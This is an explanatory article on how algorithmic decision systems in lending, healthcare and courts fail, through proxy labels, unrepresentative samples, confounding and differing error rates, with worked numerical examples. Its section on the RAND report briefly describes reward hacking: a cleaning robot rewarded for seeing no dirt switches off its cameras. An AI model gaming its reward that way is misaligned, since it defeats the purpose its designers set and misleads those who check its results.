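# Failures of algorithmic decision systems from unrepresentative samples, wrong objectives, cultural variation and confounding

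## How a decision algorithm is built and where it can fail

An algorithmic decision system gives each person or item a score and then applies a rule that turns the score into a decision. Banks use these systems to decide who gets a loan, hospitals to choose patients for extra care, police departments to direct patrols, and websites to order a feed. An early example is the first credit score, which the Fair Isaac Corporation introduced in 1958 (Albanesi and Vamossy, *Credit Scores*, 2024). Many newer systems use machine learning, in which a program derives the scoring formula from records of past cases.

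An algorithmic decision system can fail even when its code has no bugs. The cause may be the records, the quantity the program optimizes, or the way people use the scores and react to them. An invented lender shows where each cause can arise. The lender makes personal loans and wants to know, on the day someone applies, how likely that person is to default.

### From the population to the decision

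The population is everyone the system will judge, which here means all adults who will apply for a loan over the next two years. The lender has no data on them yet, so it works from a sample, the records of 50,000 past borrowers. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, call the people in the sample the development population and the people the system later scores the use population. The two may not be alike, because the lender's sample includes only people it approved, while the system will score everyone who applies.

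Real credit data have gaps too. For the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007), staff obtained a random sample of 301,536 credit records. About 20% of the people in the sample had neither of the two commercial scores the study used, mostly because they had too few active accounts.

Features are the facts about each applicant that go into the model, such as existing debts, missed payments and the length of the credit history. Albanesi and Vamossy used 79 features in a model they built from the credit bureau Experian's files to predict default. US law forbids credit-scoring models from using race, sex or religion.

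The label is the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. The lender writes 1 if a borrower fell 90 or more days behind on any debt within two years, and 0 otherwise. Conventional credit scores use the same definition, and so did Albanesi and Vamossy. This label differs a little from the lender's target, the outcome it cares about, which is whether this loan will lose money. A label that stands in for the target is called a proxy label. A borrower labeled 1 may have paid 100 days late but in full, and a borrower labeled 0 may default in the third year. In *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan warn that any single yes-or-no measure of default is typically an oversimplification.

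The objective is the quantity that training minimizes or maximizes. A common choice is the average squared gap between the prediction and the label. With unlimited data, the formula that minimizes this average would output, for each combination of features, the share of people with that combination who default, so the lender can read the model's output, the score, as a probability.

Before using the model, the lender tests it on records kept out of training. Albanesi and Vamossy trained their model on one quarter's data and tested it on data from eight quarters later, so that no outcome from the test period could leak into training.

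The lender rejects applicants who score above the threshold and approves the rest. Only approved applicants produce new repayment records, and the lender trains its next model on those records. This creates a feedback loop, in which decisions shape later training data. Decisions can also change the outcomes being predicted, since charging risky borrowers a higher interest rate may make them more likely to default. The standard mathematics of classification assumes that decisions do not affect outcomes, but Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan note that this assumption often fails in practice.

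### Error rates and calibration

Suppose the lender tests its model on 1,000 past borrowers and gets these counts.

| Predicted chance of default | Borrowers | Defaulted | Repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 400 | 20 | 380 |
| 10% | 300 | 30 | 270 |
| 20% | 150 | 30 | 120 |
| 40% | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| All | 1,000 | 150 | 850 |

The threshold depends on how much a default costs relative to what a good loan earns. For illustration, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan assume that a default costs six times as much. If a good loan earns 1 unit, a loan with default probability p earns 1 − p and loses 6p on average, so lending is profitable only if p is below 1/7, or about 14%. The lender therefore approves the people in the 5% and 10% rows and flags the other 300 as likely defaulters.

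In default prediction, the "positive" outcome is usually the bad one, which often causes confusion. A false positive is a person the system flagged who repaid. There are 120 + 60 + 20 = 200 of them among 850 repayers, so the false positive rate is 200/850, or 24%. A false negative is a defaulter the system did not flag. There are 50 among 150 defaulters, so the false negative rate is 33%. Raising the threshold so that only the bottom two rows are flagged cuts the false positive rate to 9% but raises the false negative rate to 53%. Moving the threshold lowers one error rate at the expense of the other, so reducing both requires a better score.

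The lender would make less profit if it chose the threshold that maximized accuracy, the share of correct decisions. With the threshold at 1/7, it decides correctly for 750 of 1,000 people and earns 350 units (650 good loans minus six times 50 bad ones). With the threshold at 1/2, which maximizes accuracy, it would flag only the 50 people in the 60% row and decide correctly for 860, but its profit would drop to 110 units.

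A score is calibrated if, among all the people who receive it, the share who have the outcome equals the score. In the table, 150 borrowers scored 20%, and 30 of them (20%) defaulted. The other rows match as well. A score that is calibrated for everyone who receives it may not be calibrated for groups among them. For example, the 20% row would still match if 50 of the 150 borrowers were recent immigrants, of whom 4 defaulted (8%), while 26 of the other 100 defaulted (26%). A calibrated score may also not be useful. Giving all 1,000 borrowers the overall default rate of 15% as their score would be calibrated, but it would not help the lender decide whom to approve.

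In Albanesi and Vamossy's test, the model's predicted default rate was within five percentage points of the actual rate in every risk category. The conventional credit score was less accurate, placing 41% of consumers in a category that did not match their actual risk. "Subprime" borrowers had an overall default rate of 44%, but 22% of them behaved like the next safer group, which had a default rate of 22%, and 15% behaved like the next riskier group, which had a default rate of 68%.

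A score can also be calibrated in two groups but have different error rates in each. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 borrowers, and every borrower has a score of either 10% or 40%. The score is calibrated in both groups, and the lender flags everyone at 40%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Score 10%: repaid, defaulted | 720, 80 | 360, 40 |
| Score 40%: repaid, defaulted | 120, 80 | 360, 240 |
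| False positive rate | 120/840 = 14% | 360/720 = 50% |
| False negative rate | 80/160 = 50% | 40/280 = 14% |

A score of 40% means the same thing in both groups, but a person who would have repaid is three and a half times as likely to be refused in group B. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan show that when groups differ in how often the outcome occurs, even the best possible predictor will generally have different error rates for each. The system's owner has to decide whether it matters more that scores mean the same thing in both groups or that error rates are equal.

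### Four places where the chain can break

*An Intelligence in Our Image* (Osoba and Welser, 2017), a report for the American research organization RAND Corporation, lists four technical factors that promote bias: sample-size disparity, hacked reward functions, cultural differences and confounding covariates. Osoba and Welser credit the computer scientist Moritz Hardt's essay *How big data is unfair* (2014) for sample-size disparity and cultural differences, and they take reward hacking from a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues. For confounding covariates, they draw on the legal scholarship of Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, which Hardt had also recommended on that point.

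Sample-size disparity arises when the data is sampled. Models generally improve with more data, and Hardt points out that there is by definition proportionately less data about minorities. If 500 of the lender's 50,000 records belong to recent immigrants, the model has only 1% of the data from which to learn any patterns particular to them. Careful sampling does not fully prevent this, since even a perfectly random sample will contain few members of a small minority. A sample can also have the wrong composition, as the lender's does because it omits everyone the lender refused. The term "sample imbalance" covers both problems.

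Cultural differences can affect both the features and the label, when the same recorded fact means different things in different groups. Hardt gives the example of a social network that tries to tell real names from fake ones, where a unique name is a warning sign in one group but ordinary in another. For the lender, an empty credit history at age 40 may be a bad sign if the applicant grew up in the country, but uninformative if they arrived last year.

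A small sample of a minority group is a much worse problem when a feature means something different in that group than in the majority. The majority's records, which would otherwise improve the model's predictions for the minority, then make them worse, and the overall error rate may hide the damage. Hardt notes that a 5% error can mean a model is right about everyone in the majority and wrong about half of the minority, as happens when the minority makes up a tenth of the cases.

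A hacked reward function is a failure of the objective. The term comes from systems that learn by trial and error, such as a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no dirt and switches off its cameras. Osoba and Welser extend it to people who learn which irrelevant but easily produced signals raise a credit score. This fault appears only once the system is in use.

RAND's list is not complete. Suresh and Guttag's framework named six sources of harm in its early version and seven in the later one, which *Bias in Automated Speaker Recognition* (2022) sets out. Some closely match RAND's headings, such as "representation bias", which is a problem of the sample, and "aggregation bias", which means fitting one model to groups that need different ones. Others are not on RAND's list, including testing on the wrong people and "deployment bias", where people use a model in ways its builders did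 not plan for, as when a judge reads a risk score in a way they did not expect. *ECHO* (2025), a framework for anticipating harm from AI, still sorts faults by the stage at which they enter.

### Two meanings of "confounding"

Under RAND's fourth heading, Osoba and Welser use "confounding covariates" in an unusual sense, to mean features that let a model infer an attribute its designers removed. For example, if a lender deletes race from its data but keeps the postcode, a model can often recover much of the same information from the postcode. "Proxy feature" is a clearer name for such an input.

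Gelman and Hill, in *Causal inference using regression on the treatment variable*, describe a confounding covariate as a variable that predicts both who gets a treatment and how they fare afterwards. Their example is a useless medical treatment that goes mainly to healthier patients. The treated patients do better, so the treatment looks effective, although the whole difference comes from their better health beforehand.

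The same thing can happen to the lender. Suppose its staff phone some borrowers with budgeting advice, mostly those who have just lost a job. Let β₁ be the true effect of a call on the default rate, β₂ the effect of job loss, and γ₁ the difference in job loss between borrowers who got a call and those who did not. If the lender ignores job loss, the apparent effect of a call is

β₁ + β₂γ₁.

If calls lower the default rate by 5 percentage points, job loss raises it by 30, and job loss is 40 points more common among those called, a comparison that ignores job loss gives an estimated effect of −5 + 30 × 0.4 = +7 points. The calls appear to increase default even though they reduce it. This distortion disappears if job loss has no effect on default (β₂ = 0) or is equally common in both groups (γ₁ = 0), so a confounder needs a link to both the treatment and the outcome.

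A variable that existed before the treatment and is associated with both treatment and outcome is not always a confounder. Statisticians traditionally defined confounders this way, but VanderWeele and Shpitser (2013), in *On the definition of a confounder*, explain that adjusting for some of these variables creates bias where there was none. This can happen when one hidden cause affects the variable and the treatment, and a second hidden cause affects the variable and the outcome. Comparing only people with the same value of the variable then makes the two hidden causes correlated. VanderWeele and Shpitser propose a stricter definition, under which a variable C is a confounder if there is some set of other pre-treatment variables such that adjusting for the set and C together removes the bias, while adjusting for any smaller part of that combination does not.

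For most purposes, it is enough to use the simpler definition in *Confounding caused by causal-effect covariability* (2018), in which a confounder is a variable that affects, perhaps indirectly, both the supposed cause and the outcome. A proxy feature, such as a postcode that reveals race, need not affect anything. The practical problems also differ, because the harm from a confounder comes from leaving it out, while a proxy feature lets the model recover a variable that the designers left out on purpose.

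Confounding also matters only for some uses of a model. If the lender only wants to rank borrowers by risk, a record of a phone call is a good warning sign. But a manager would be wrong to read the +7 as the effect of the calls and stop making them.

### What more data can and cannot fix

Collecting more data, the usual response to a model that treats a group badly, sometimes fails. Suresh and Guttag illustrate this with a story about two engineers. One finds that her smile detector misses too many smiling women, and she improves it by adding more pictures of women. Her colleague has a hiring model that rarely rates women as suitable, so he also collects more records of women, but the model doesn't improve. His labels are ratings that people gave to past candidates, a proxy for actual qualification, so collecting more records only adds more of the raters' judgments.

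More data would also fix some of the lender's errors and not others. More records of immigrants who borrowed would make its estimates for them more precise, provided the model can treat an empty credit history differently for people who have just arrived. More records of phone calls would leave the confounded estimate at +7 and make the lender more confident in it. More features would make the proxy problem worse, because many weak clues to race or sex add up to a strong one. Where a system produces its own data, extra records can entrench the error. In Osoba and Welser's simulation of policing, enforcement rates in two groups with the same crime rate drifted steadily apart.

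## Choosing the outcome to predict

A builder first has to choose the label, which is the outcome the algorithm learns to predict. Often nobody has recorded the outcome the builder wants to predict. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions wanted to find fraudulent benefit claims, but fraud depends on what the claimant intended. Coston explains in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) that the department used a label that marked whether a claim contained an inaccuracy, which includes honest mistakes. Other builders use past human decisions as the label. St George's Medical School withdrew an admissions algorithm that was trained on earlier decisions and had learned to screen out women and racial minorities.

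Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, list the targets and labels of eight systems, including these five.

| System | Target | Proxy label | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, used in US courts | Risk before trial | Re-arrest within two years, or missing a court date | Release or bail |
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | Child maltreatment | Placement in foster care, or repeated referrals, within two years | Whether to investigate a family |
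| Upstart | Creditworthiness | Repayment or future salary | Loan and interest rate |
| Navigate | Dropping out of school | Varies, such as enrollment until the next fall | Help for a student |
| ImpactPro | Medical risk | Healthcare costs | Place in a health programme |

Social networks often train models to predict engagement, such as clicks and likes. A model can predict these outcomes accurately and still lead to wrong decisions.

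### Accurate about cost, wrong about need

Suppose a hospital wants to offer extra care to its sickest patients. It has no record of need, so it trains a model to predict what each patient's care will cost next year. Suppose that cost equals need times access, where need is what the patient's care would cost if they could get all of it. Access is 1.0 for Group A and 0.7 for Group B, perhaps because Group B's members live farther from a clinic or cannot take time off work. The hospital admits to the extra-care program everyone with a predicted cost of $8,000 or more.

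| Need | Cost in group A | Cost in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6.0 | 4.2 |
| 8 | 8.0 (admitted) | 5.6 |
| 10 | 10.0 (admitted) | 7.0 |
| 12 | 12.0 (admitted) | 8.4 (admitted) |

A patient in group A qualifies at a need of 8, but a patient in group B qualifies only at 8/0.7, or 11.4. If need is spread evenly from 0 to 20 in both groups, the programme admits 60% of group A and 43% of group B. It misses 29% of the patients in group B whose need is above 8, but none of those in group A.

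This would happen even if the model predicted every patient's cost exactly. If the hospital checked the predictions against cost, it would find them calibrated in both groups, with no false positives or false negatives in either. It would find the fault only by comparing the predictions with need.

The harm comes from the difference in access. If everyone had an access of 0.7, cost would still rank patients correctly by need, and the hospital would only have to lower its threshold to 5.6.

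### The health-programme study

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found this fault in a commercial product that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Wang and colleagues identify the product as Optum's ImpactPro. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply tools of this type to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

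The product was trained to predict a patient's total medical spending in the following year from a year of insurance claims, using diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs, but not race. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were above the 97th percentile, and asked primary care doctors to consider those above the 55th.

Researchers can rarely examine the workings of a commercial algorithm, but Obermeyer and colleagues had the inputs and scores of one, along with the patients' later outcomes. They studied 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white, all of them insured, between 2013 and 2015. They compared the health of Black and white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Laboratory results and vital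 signs also showed that, at any given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anemia.

The score looked fair when measured against cost. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5%, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. The two results are consistent because Black patients cost $1,801 less a year on average than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They had fewer inpatient operations and specialist visits, but more emergency care and dialysis. The study did not establish why. Its authors suggest that poverty makes care harder to reach even for people with insurance, and that distrust of doctors and doctors' own biases also contribute.

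### What happened when the label changed

To see how much the label mattered, the researchers trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label. The first predicted total cost, the second predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up that year. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

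| Label | Black patients in the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of avoidable costs | Group's share of chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The hospital would predict total spending somewhat less accurately, but it would predict avoidable spending, which these programmes mainly reduce, almost as accurately as before.

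The study's best-known figure, a rise in the Black share from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a separate simulation. The researchers replaced healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The simulation used patients' actual health, which is not known when a model makes its predictions, so 46.5% measures the size of the disparity and does not predict the result of training a model on a new label.

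The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country and confirmed the bias. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined health and cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. This reduction reflects how the revised score ranked patients in existing data. At publication the new label was still planned for a future version, so the researchers could not yet measure whether it changed who got care or how they fared.

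### How labels and targets come apart

*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects, to show what can make a label differ from its target. In the hospital example, X is the claims data given to the model, and Z is what only the doctor sees, such as how a patient looks in the consulting room. D is the decision to enroll the patient, Y* is the patient's need, which nobody observes, and Y is the recorded cost. Arrows run from X and Z to D, and from D to both Y* and Y.

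Guerdan and colleagues distinguish five sources of bias:

- Measurement error is a systematic difference between Y and Y*, such as the effect of poor access on cost.
- Intervention effects arise because the decision changes the outcome. Enrolling a patient may improve their health and raise their costs at the same time, so the label gets worse while the target gets better.
- Selective labels are outcomes missing because of an earlier decision, as when a court cannot observe whether a jailed defendant would have reoffended.
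- Selection bias arises when X or Z influenced past decisions, so that some groups have too many or too few recorded outcomes.
- Confounding arises when the confounder is part of Z, where the model cannot see it.

Measurement error can affect any label. The other four matter only when the decision influences the outcome, as it does in most real uses. They don't matter for a model that only estimates the calories in a meal from a photograph, because no decision changes how many calories the meal contains.

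This account divides the builder's work into two steps. A measurement model first estimates the target from the records:

Ŷ* = Fₘ(X, Zᵣ, D, Y),

where Zᵣ is information that the builder has during development but the system will not have in use, which for legal reasons may include race. A prediction model then learns to estimate Ŷ* from X alone. In the hospital example, the measurement model could divide each past patient's cost by their group's access, and the prediction model would learn to predict the result.

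The builder can use records kept out of training to test the prediction model but not the measurement model, because no record contains Y*. Every system has a measurement model, even if nobody wrote it down. For example, a builder who trains directly on cost has assumed that Y* = Y.

Other methods rely on different assumptions, which can also fail. One uses the experts' decision as the label wherever experts consistently agree, and the recorded outcome elsewhere. This works badly if the experts share a bias. Another, latent class analysis, combines several labels on the assumption that their errors are unrelated once the target is known. Cost, clinic visits and prescriptions would violate that assumption, since poor access to care lowers all three.

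### Checking a label

Social scientists have long had to measure things they cannot observe directly, such as intelligence or depression. They say a measure has construct validity if it captures what they meant to measure. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) applies several of the social scientists' checks for validity to algorithms.

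Face validity means that the label appears to measure the target. Healthcare cost meets this weak requirement because sicker people generally cost more to treat. A reviewer can learn more from the Oracle Test, a thought experiment that Guerdan and colleagues recommend. The reviewer imagines a model that predicts the label perfectly and asks what concerns remain. With such a model at the hospital, people in group B would still have to be sicker to get in.

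A label has convergent validity if it agrees with another measure of the same target taken at the same time, and predictive validity if it predicts a related later outcome. The developers of the Allegheny tool, which helps a Pennsylvania county decide which families to investigate, argued that their foster-care label had predictive validity because children whom the tool scored as likely to enter foster care were more likely to go to hospital with an injury. But Coston and colleagues warn that a second measure may have the same limitations as the first.

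One practical way to run these checks is to train a model on one label and test it on others, comparing who is in the top group as well as overall accuracy. In the health-programme study, each of the three models predicted the other two outcomes reasonably well, so a reviewer who looked only at accuracy might have called the labels interchangeable. But the makeup of the top group differed between the models.

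The most direct check is whether the label's error differs by group. The reviewer takes people with the same need and compares their labels, as Obermeyer and colleagues did when they found the $1,801 gap. This requires some other measure of need. *RISED* (2026), a framework for evaluating healthcare AI before hospitals use it, sets three conditions for such a measure:

- It must not be calculated from the training label or from the features used to construct that label.
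- A clinician must be able to defend it as a measure of need, as opposed to use of services.
- It must come from outside the data that feed the model.

*RISED* then asks for a rank correlation of at least 0.70 between scores and need, and for no group's scores to be more than 10 percentage points above or below its average need. If the result depends on which measure of need is used, the hospital should obtain a more independent measure, but it does not automatically have to stop using the model.

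A count of diagnosed conditions does not fully meet these requirements, because a patient who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), a paper on data bias and the EU's AI Act, lists underdiagnosis among the common faults of medical labels. If Black patients had more undiagnosed illness, the true gap in health was larger than the diagnosed gap of 4.8 conditions against 3.8. Blood pressure readings are better evidence because they came from health records, while the product used only insurance claims.

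Where no good measure of need exists, a reviewer can still ask how large the label's error would have to be to change the conclusion. If the hospital would tolerate a need threshold up to 10% higher in group B than in group A, group B's access would have to be at least 1/1.1, or 91%, of group A's to stay within that limit. The hospital may be able to judge whether access is plausibly that high without knowing the exact figure.

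### Testing for an unwanted prediction

A measure has discriminant validity if it does not capture something it should not. A depression questionnaire that predicts anxiety just as well as depression lacks it. Coston turned this idea into a statistical test. The test compares how well a score predicts acceptable labels with how well it predicts an unacceptable one, such as race. It first recalibrates the score separately for each outcome, then calculates the prediction error for every person. The model passes only if the error on the unacceptable outcome is significantly larger.

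Coston applied the test to a model that used admission-test scores and college grades to predict whether law students would have above-median first-year grades. The acceptable labels were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed for gender but not for race, which was the outcome it predicted best for 91% of students.

That 91% partly reflects the make-up of the data, in which 93% of students were white. The test used log loss, which penalizes wrong predictions more heavily when they are made with more confidence. Guessing a 93% chance of being white for every student gives an average log loss of 0.25, while guessing a 50% chance of above-median grades gives 0.69. Predictions of race would therefore have a lower loss than predictions of first-year grades even if the score contained no information about race.

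The AUC is a better indication because it does not depend on how common the outcome is. It is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen person who has the outcome above a randomly chosen person who does not. The AUC was 0.89 for race and 0.63 for first-year grades, so the model did separate students by race much better than by the outcome it was trained on.

COMPAS failed the test for both age and race, though only narrowly for race, with a p-value of 0.0255 against a limit of 0.025. Its AUC was 0.70 for predicting re-arrest and 0.69 for predicting whether someone was under 25. Coston treats a failed test as inconclusive, since the sample may be too small to show a difference. Passing would also be inconclusive, because a score can predict re-arrest better than it predicts race even if re-arrest is a poor measure of crime.

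### Whether to predict at all

Obermeyer and colleagues concluded that label biases are fixable, but Wang and colleagues are much less hopeful. Wang and colleagues use the term "predictive optimization" for systems that use machine learning to predict a future outcome for an individual and base a decision about that person on the prediction. For example, a college uses predictive optimization if it admits applicants according to their predicted first-year grades, but not if it sets a fixed test-score requirement. They found 47 possible examples in 387 articles, reports and web pages, and studied eight in detail.

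They make seven objections and find at least partial evidence for each in all eight systems. One is that labels differ from the targets they stand in for. Social scientists also use proxies, but usually to study averages, whereas here an error affects a particular person. The others are that good predictions may not lead to good decisions, that training data rarely match the people judged, that social outcomes are hard to predict, that groups face different error rates, that people cannot effectively contest decisions, and that people change their behavior to suit the measure (Goodhart's law).

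Their discussion of hip and knee replacements shows how the first two of these problems combine. Kleinberg and colleagues proposed predicting which patients would die between one and twelve months after surgery, so that hospitals could operate on others instead. By their estimate, replacing the riskiest 10% would avoid 10,512 futile operations but postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived. Wang and colleagues add that survival is a poor measure of benefit, since a survivor may have serious complications and patients differ in how much risk they will accept for less pain.

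They conclude that developers should have to justify such a system before using it, whereas critics now have to prove it harmful. They do not want to ban prediction. An agency that predicts who might want a vacation and sends them advertisements needs little justification, but a court that detains people based on predictions needs far more, because the consequences are severe and the defendant cannot go elsewhere.

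The main reply is that the human judgments these systems replace have the same faults. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that human judgment is inconsistent, costly and biased, and that officials' rules are often crude, rarely tested and open to lobbying. A judge deciding on bail cannot observe future crime any better than COMPAS can. A long line of research has also found that statistical scores outperform experts at many prediction tasks.

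That research is less decisive than it sounds, because studies usually score both experts and algorithms against the recorded label. Guerdan and colleagues point out that experts often aim at something broader. For example, a doctor who enrolls a very sick patient with low expected costs has made a good decision based on need, but a study that uses cost as the label would count it as a mistake.

In the health-programme study, doctors could see further information about the patients the algorithm referred to them, and 19.2% of the patients enrolled were Black. Enrolling patients at random among those with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference could easily be chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health would have given 29.2%. In this case, a better label would have raised the share of Black patients far more than human review did. However, the doctors were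 working from the algorithm's referrals, so the result is weak evidence of how they would have chosen on their own.

Fixing a label depends largely on having an independent measure of the target. The hospital had blood tests, but courts have no comparable record of crimes that never led to an arrest. Policing also concentrates on poorer neighborhoods, so switching from one police record to another may leave the error in place. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* notes that the statistical corrections proposed for biased labels rely on simplifying assumptions.

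Wang and colleagues accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative would cause other serious harms. They suggest alternatives such as a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard, or simple public categories. US authorities used such categories when COVID-19 vaccines were scarce, giving priority to groups such as older people and healthcare workers instead of ranking individuals by predicted risk of death. Age was still a rough predictor of that risk, but people could understand the rules, plan around them and argue about who should come first.

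## Checking that the sample represents the people to be judged

Once the builder has a label that measures the target well, the next thing to check is the sample. Sample imbalance, whether a wrong make-up or too few cases from one group, can produce a model that works well on average and badly for a minority. (Outcomes missing because of past decisions are a separate problem.)

### How an average hides a small group

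Suppose a system judges 10,000 people and is wrong about 500 of them, an error rate of 5%. If 9,500 of these people belong to a group with a 4% error rate, they account for 380 of the errors. The other 500 people account for the remaining 120, so their error rate is 24%. The overall error rate doesn't show that this smaller group makes up a twentieth of the people judged but receives about a quarter of the errors.

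Training can make the problem worse because most models are trained to minimize the average error. Suppose a small change to the formula corrects 19 errors in the large group and adds 15 in the small one. The average error falls from 5% to 4.96%, so training tends to keep the change, even though the small group's error rate rises from 24% to 27%.

One check is to calculate the error rate separately for each group. This is less reliable for groups that are rare in the training data, because they are usually rare in the test data too.

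### How many cases a test needs

If a model makes 10 errors on 200 cases, its measured error rate p is 5%. The 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

where n is the number of cases. Here it comes to 3 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 8%.

Comparing two groups takes far more cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between error rates p₁ and p₂, a tester needs about

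n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

cases in each group. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detection, called the test's power, at 80%. Telling 5% from 8% takes about 1,055 cases per group, and telling 5% from 6.5% takes about 3,770. With only 200 cases per group, a tester would miss the difference between 5% and 8% about three times in four. A small test that finds "no statistically significant difference" is therefore weak evidence that the groups fare equally.

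In *Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis*, Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2026) use a similar formula and propose the required sample size as a measure of fairness. One face recognition model they compare recognized 65% of Asian women and 80% of Asian men, a gap that would take about 150 cases per group to detect. Another recognized 93.4% of Black women and 93.8% of Black men, a gap that would take almost 89,000 cases per group to detect.

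A tester who samples at random has to collect many cases to get enough from a small group. If the group makes up 5% of the population and has the 8% error rate, the test needs about 13,300 people, about 660 of them from the small group. Deliberately recruiting members of the small group takes far fewer people.

### Why a model makes more errors on one group

Knowing that error rates differ between groups is not enough to identify the cause. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) splits each group's error into noise, bias and variance. "Bias" here is a statistical term and does not mean prejudice.

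For example, the lender's model scored 150 borrowers at 20%. Of these, 50 were recent immigrants, who defaulted only 8% of the time. The three parts of the average squared error for these immigrants are as follows.

- Noise is the error that remains even for the best possible prediction from the available features. A model that correctly gave each immigrant an 8% risk would still not know which of them would default, and its error would be 0.08 × 0.92 = 0.0736.
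- Bias is the error that comes from the model's typical prediction being wrong. A model that cannot tell immigrants from other borrowers predicts 20% for everyone, which adds (0.20 − 0.08)² = 0.0144.
- Variance is the error that comes from the luck of the sample. If the lender instead estimates the immigrants' default rate from n of their own records, the estimate will differ from one sample to the next, which adds 0.0736/n on average.

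With 5 immigrant records, the variance of a separate estimate (0.0147) is slightly larger than the bias it removes. With 50 records, the variance falls to 0.0015 and the separate estimate is clearly better. Real models need far more records than this because they learn patterns across many features. When Chen and colleagues fitted a separate model for each group, both groups' error rates rose because each model had less data.

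The gap between two groups is the sum of the differences in the three parts:

gap = (N₁ − N₂) + (B₁ − B₂) + (V₁ − V₂).

For yes-or-no decisions the parts need weights, because a random change in a wrong prediction can make it right, but the same split applies.

More records of the same kind reduce variance, but reducing bias takes a more flexible model, and reducing noise takes new features. Chen and colleagues prove that if two groups differ in noise, no model can give them equal expected error unless the builder finds new information or accepts worse predictions than the best available.

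### Learning curves

A learning curve shows how a group's error falls as the training data grow. For many kinds of model it roughly follows

error = αn^(−β) + δ,

where n is the number of records from the group and α, β and δ are constants that differ between groups. The first term shrinks toward zero as n grows. The floor, δ, is the noise plus whatever bias remains with unlimited data. The table shows two invented groups, both with β = 1/2.

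| Records from the group | Error in group A | Error in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 24% | 24% |
| 4,000 | 17% | 23.5% |
| 16,000 | 13.5% | 23.25% |
| Unlimited | 10% | 23% |

At 1,000 records, the system appears to serve groups A and B equally badly, but collecting more records would help group A a great deal and group B hardly at all.

A builder can draw the first part of the curve without collecting new data by training models on random subsets of the existing data and testing each one on records kept out of training. The floor is harder to estimate because the first term makes up most of the error at realistic sample sizes. The curve also doesn't show how much of the floor is bias and how much is noise. To check for bias, the builder can try a more flexible model on the same features. Changing the model doesn't change the noise, so any drop in the floor is a reduction in bias.

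Chen and colleagues applied this method to census records of 32,561 people, predicting who earned more than $50,000 a year. Increasing the training data from 1,000 to 10,000 records cut the gap between men's and women's false negative rates by 40%. With the full data, the model missed 45% of high-earning women and 39% of high-earning men, and they estimated from fitted curves that unlimited data would narrow this gap from 6 points to about 4. The gap in false positive rates, about 8 points with the full data, would not shrink. The gap in false negative rates was widest among managers and executives, where the model missed 41% of high-earning women and 16% of high-earning men. Chen and colleagues suggest that a more detailed job category might narrow that gap.

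Their hospital data show that the smallest group does not always fare worst. They predicted deaths among 25,879 intensive care patients from clinical notes. Hispanic patients had the lowest error, although they made up only 3.4% of the sample and white patients made up 71%. In a third dataset, of book reviews, errors in predicting ratings were larger for female authors, and the curves suggested that more reviews of women's books could eliminate the gap. All these analyses treat the labels as correct, so they cannot detect a bad proxy label.

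### Thin credit files and unstable predictions

In *How Costly is Noise?* (2021), the economists Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson found that US credit scores predict default less precisely for historically underserved groups, mainly because these borrowers' files contain too little information, such as only one or two accounts. Poor model fit mattered less. Blattner and Nelson estimated that making scores equally precise would cut the gap in mortgage approval rates by about half. To do this, a lender would need more information about each person, such as whether they pay their rent on time, and not just more people's files.

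Variance can also make decisions about individuals arbitrary, even when two groups have similar error rates. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, trained 101 models on resampled versions of the COMPAS data on re-arrest. For about half of the defendants, two models picked at random would agree less than 70% of the time, and for nearly a quarter, the prediction was close to a coin toss.

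The same instability can make a gap between groups appear or vanish depending on which model a researcher trains. When Cooper and colleagues combined many models and made no prediction where the models disagreed too much, most of the gaps in standard test datasets became small. On COMPAS, the difference in false positive rates between white and non-white defendants was 2 to 3 percentage points. But with one common type of model, requiring 75% agreement would have left almost half of the COMPAS defendants without a prediction, and someone would still have to decide their cases.

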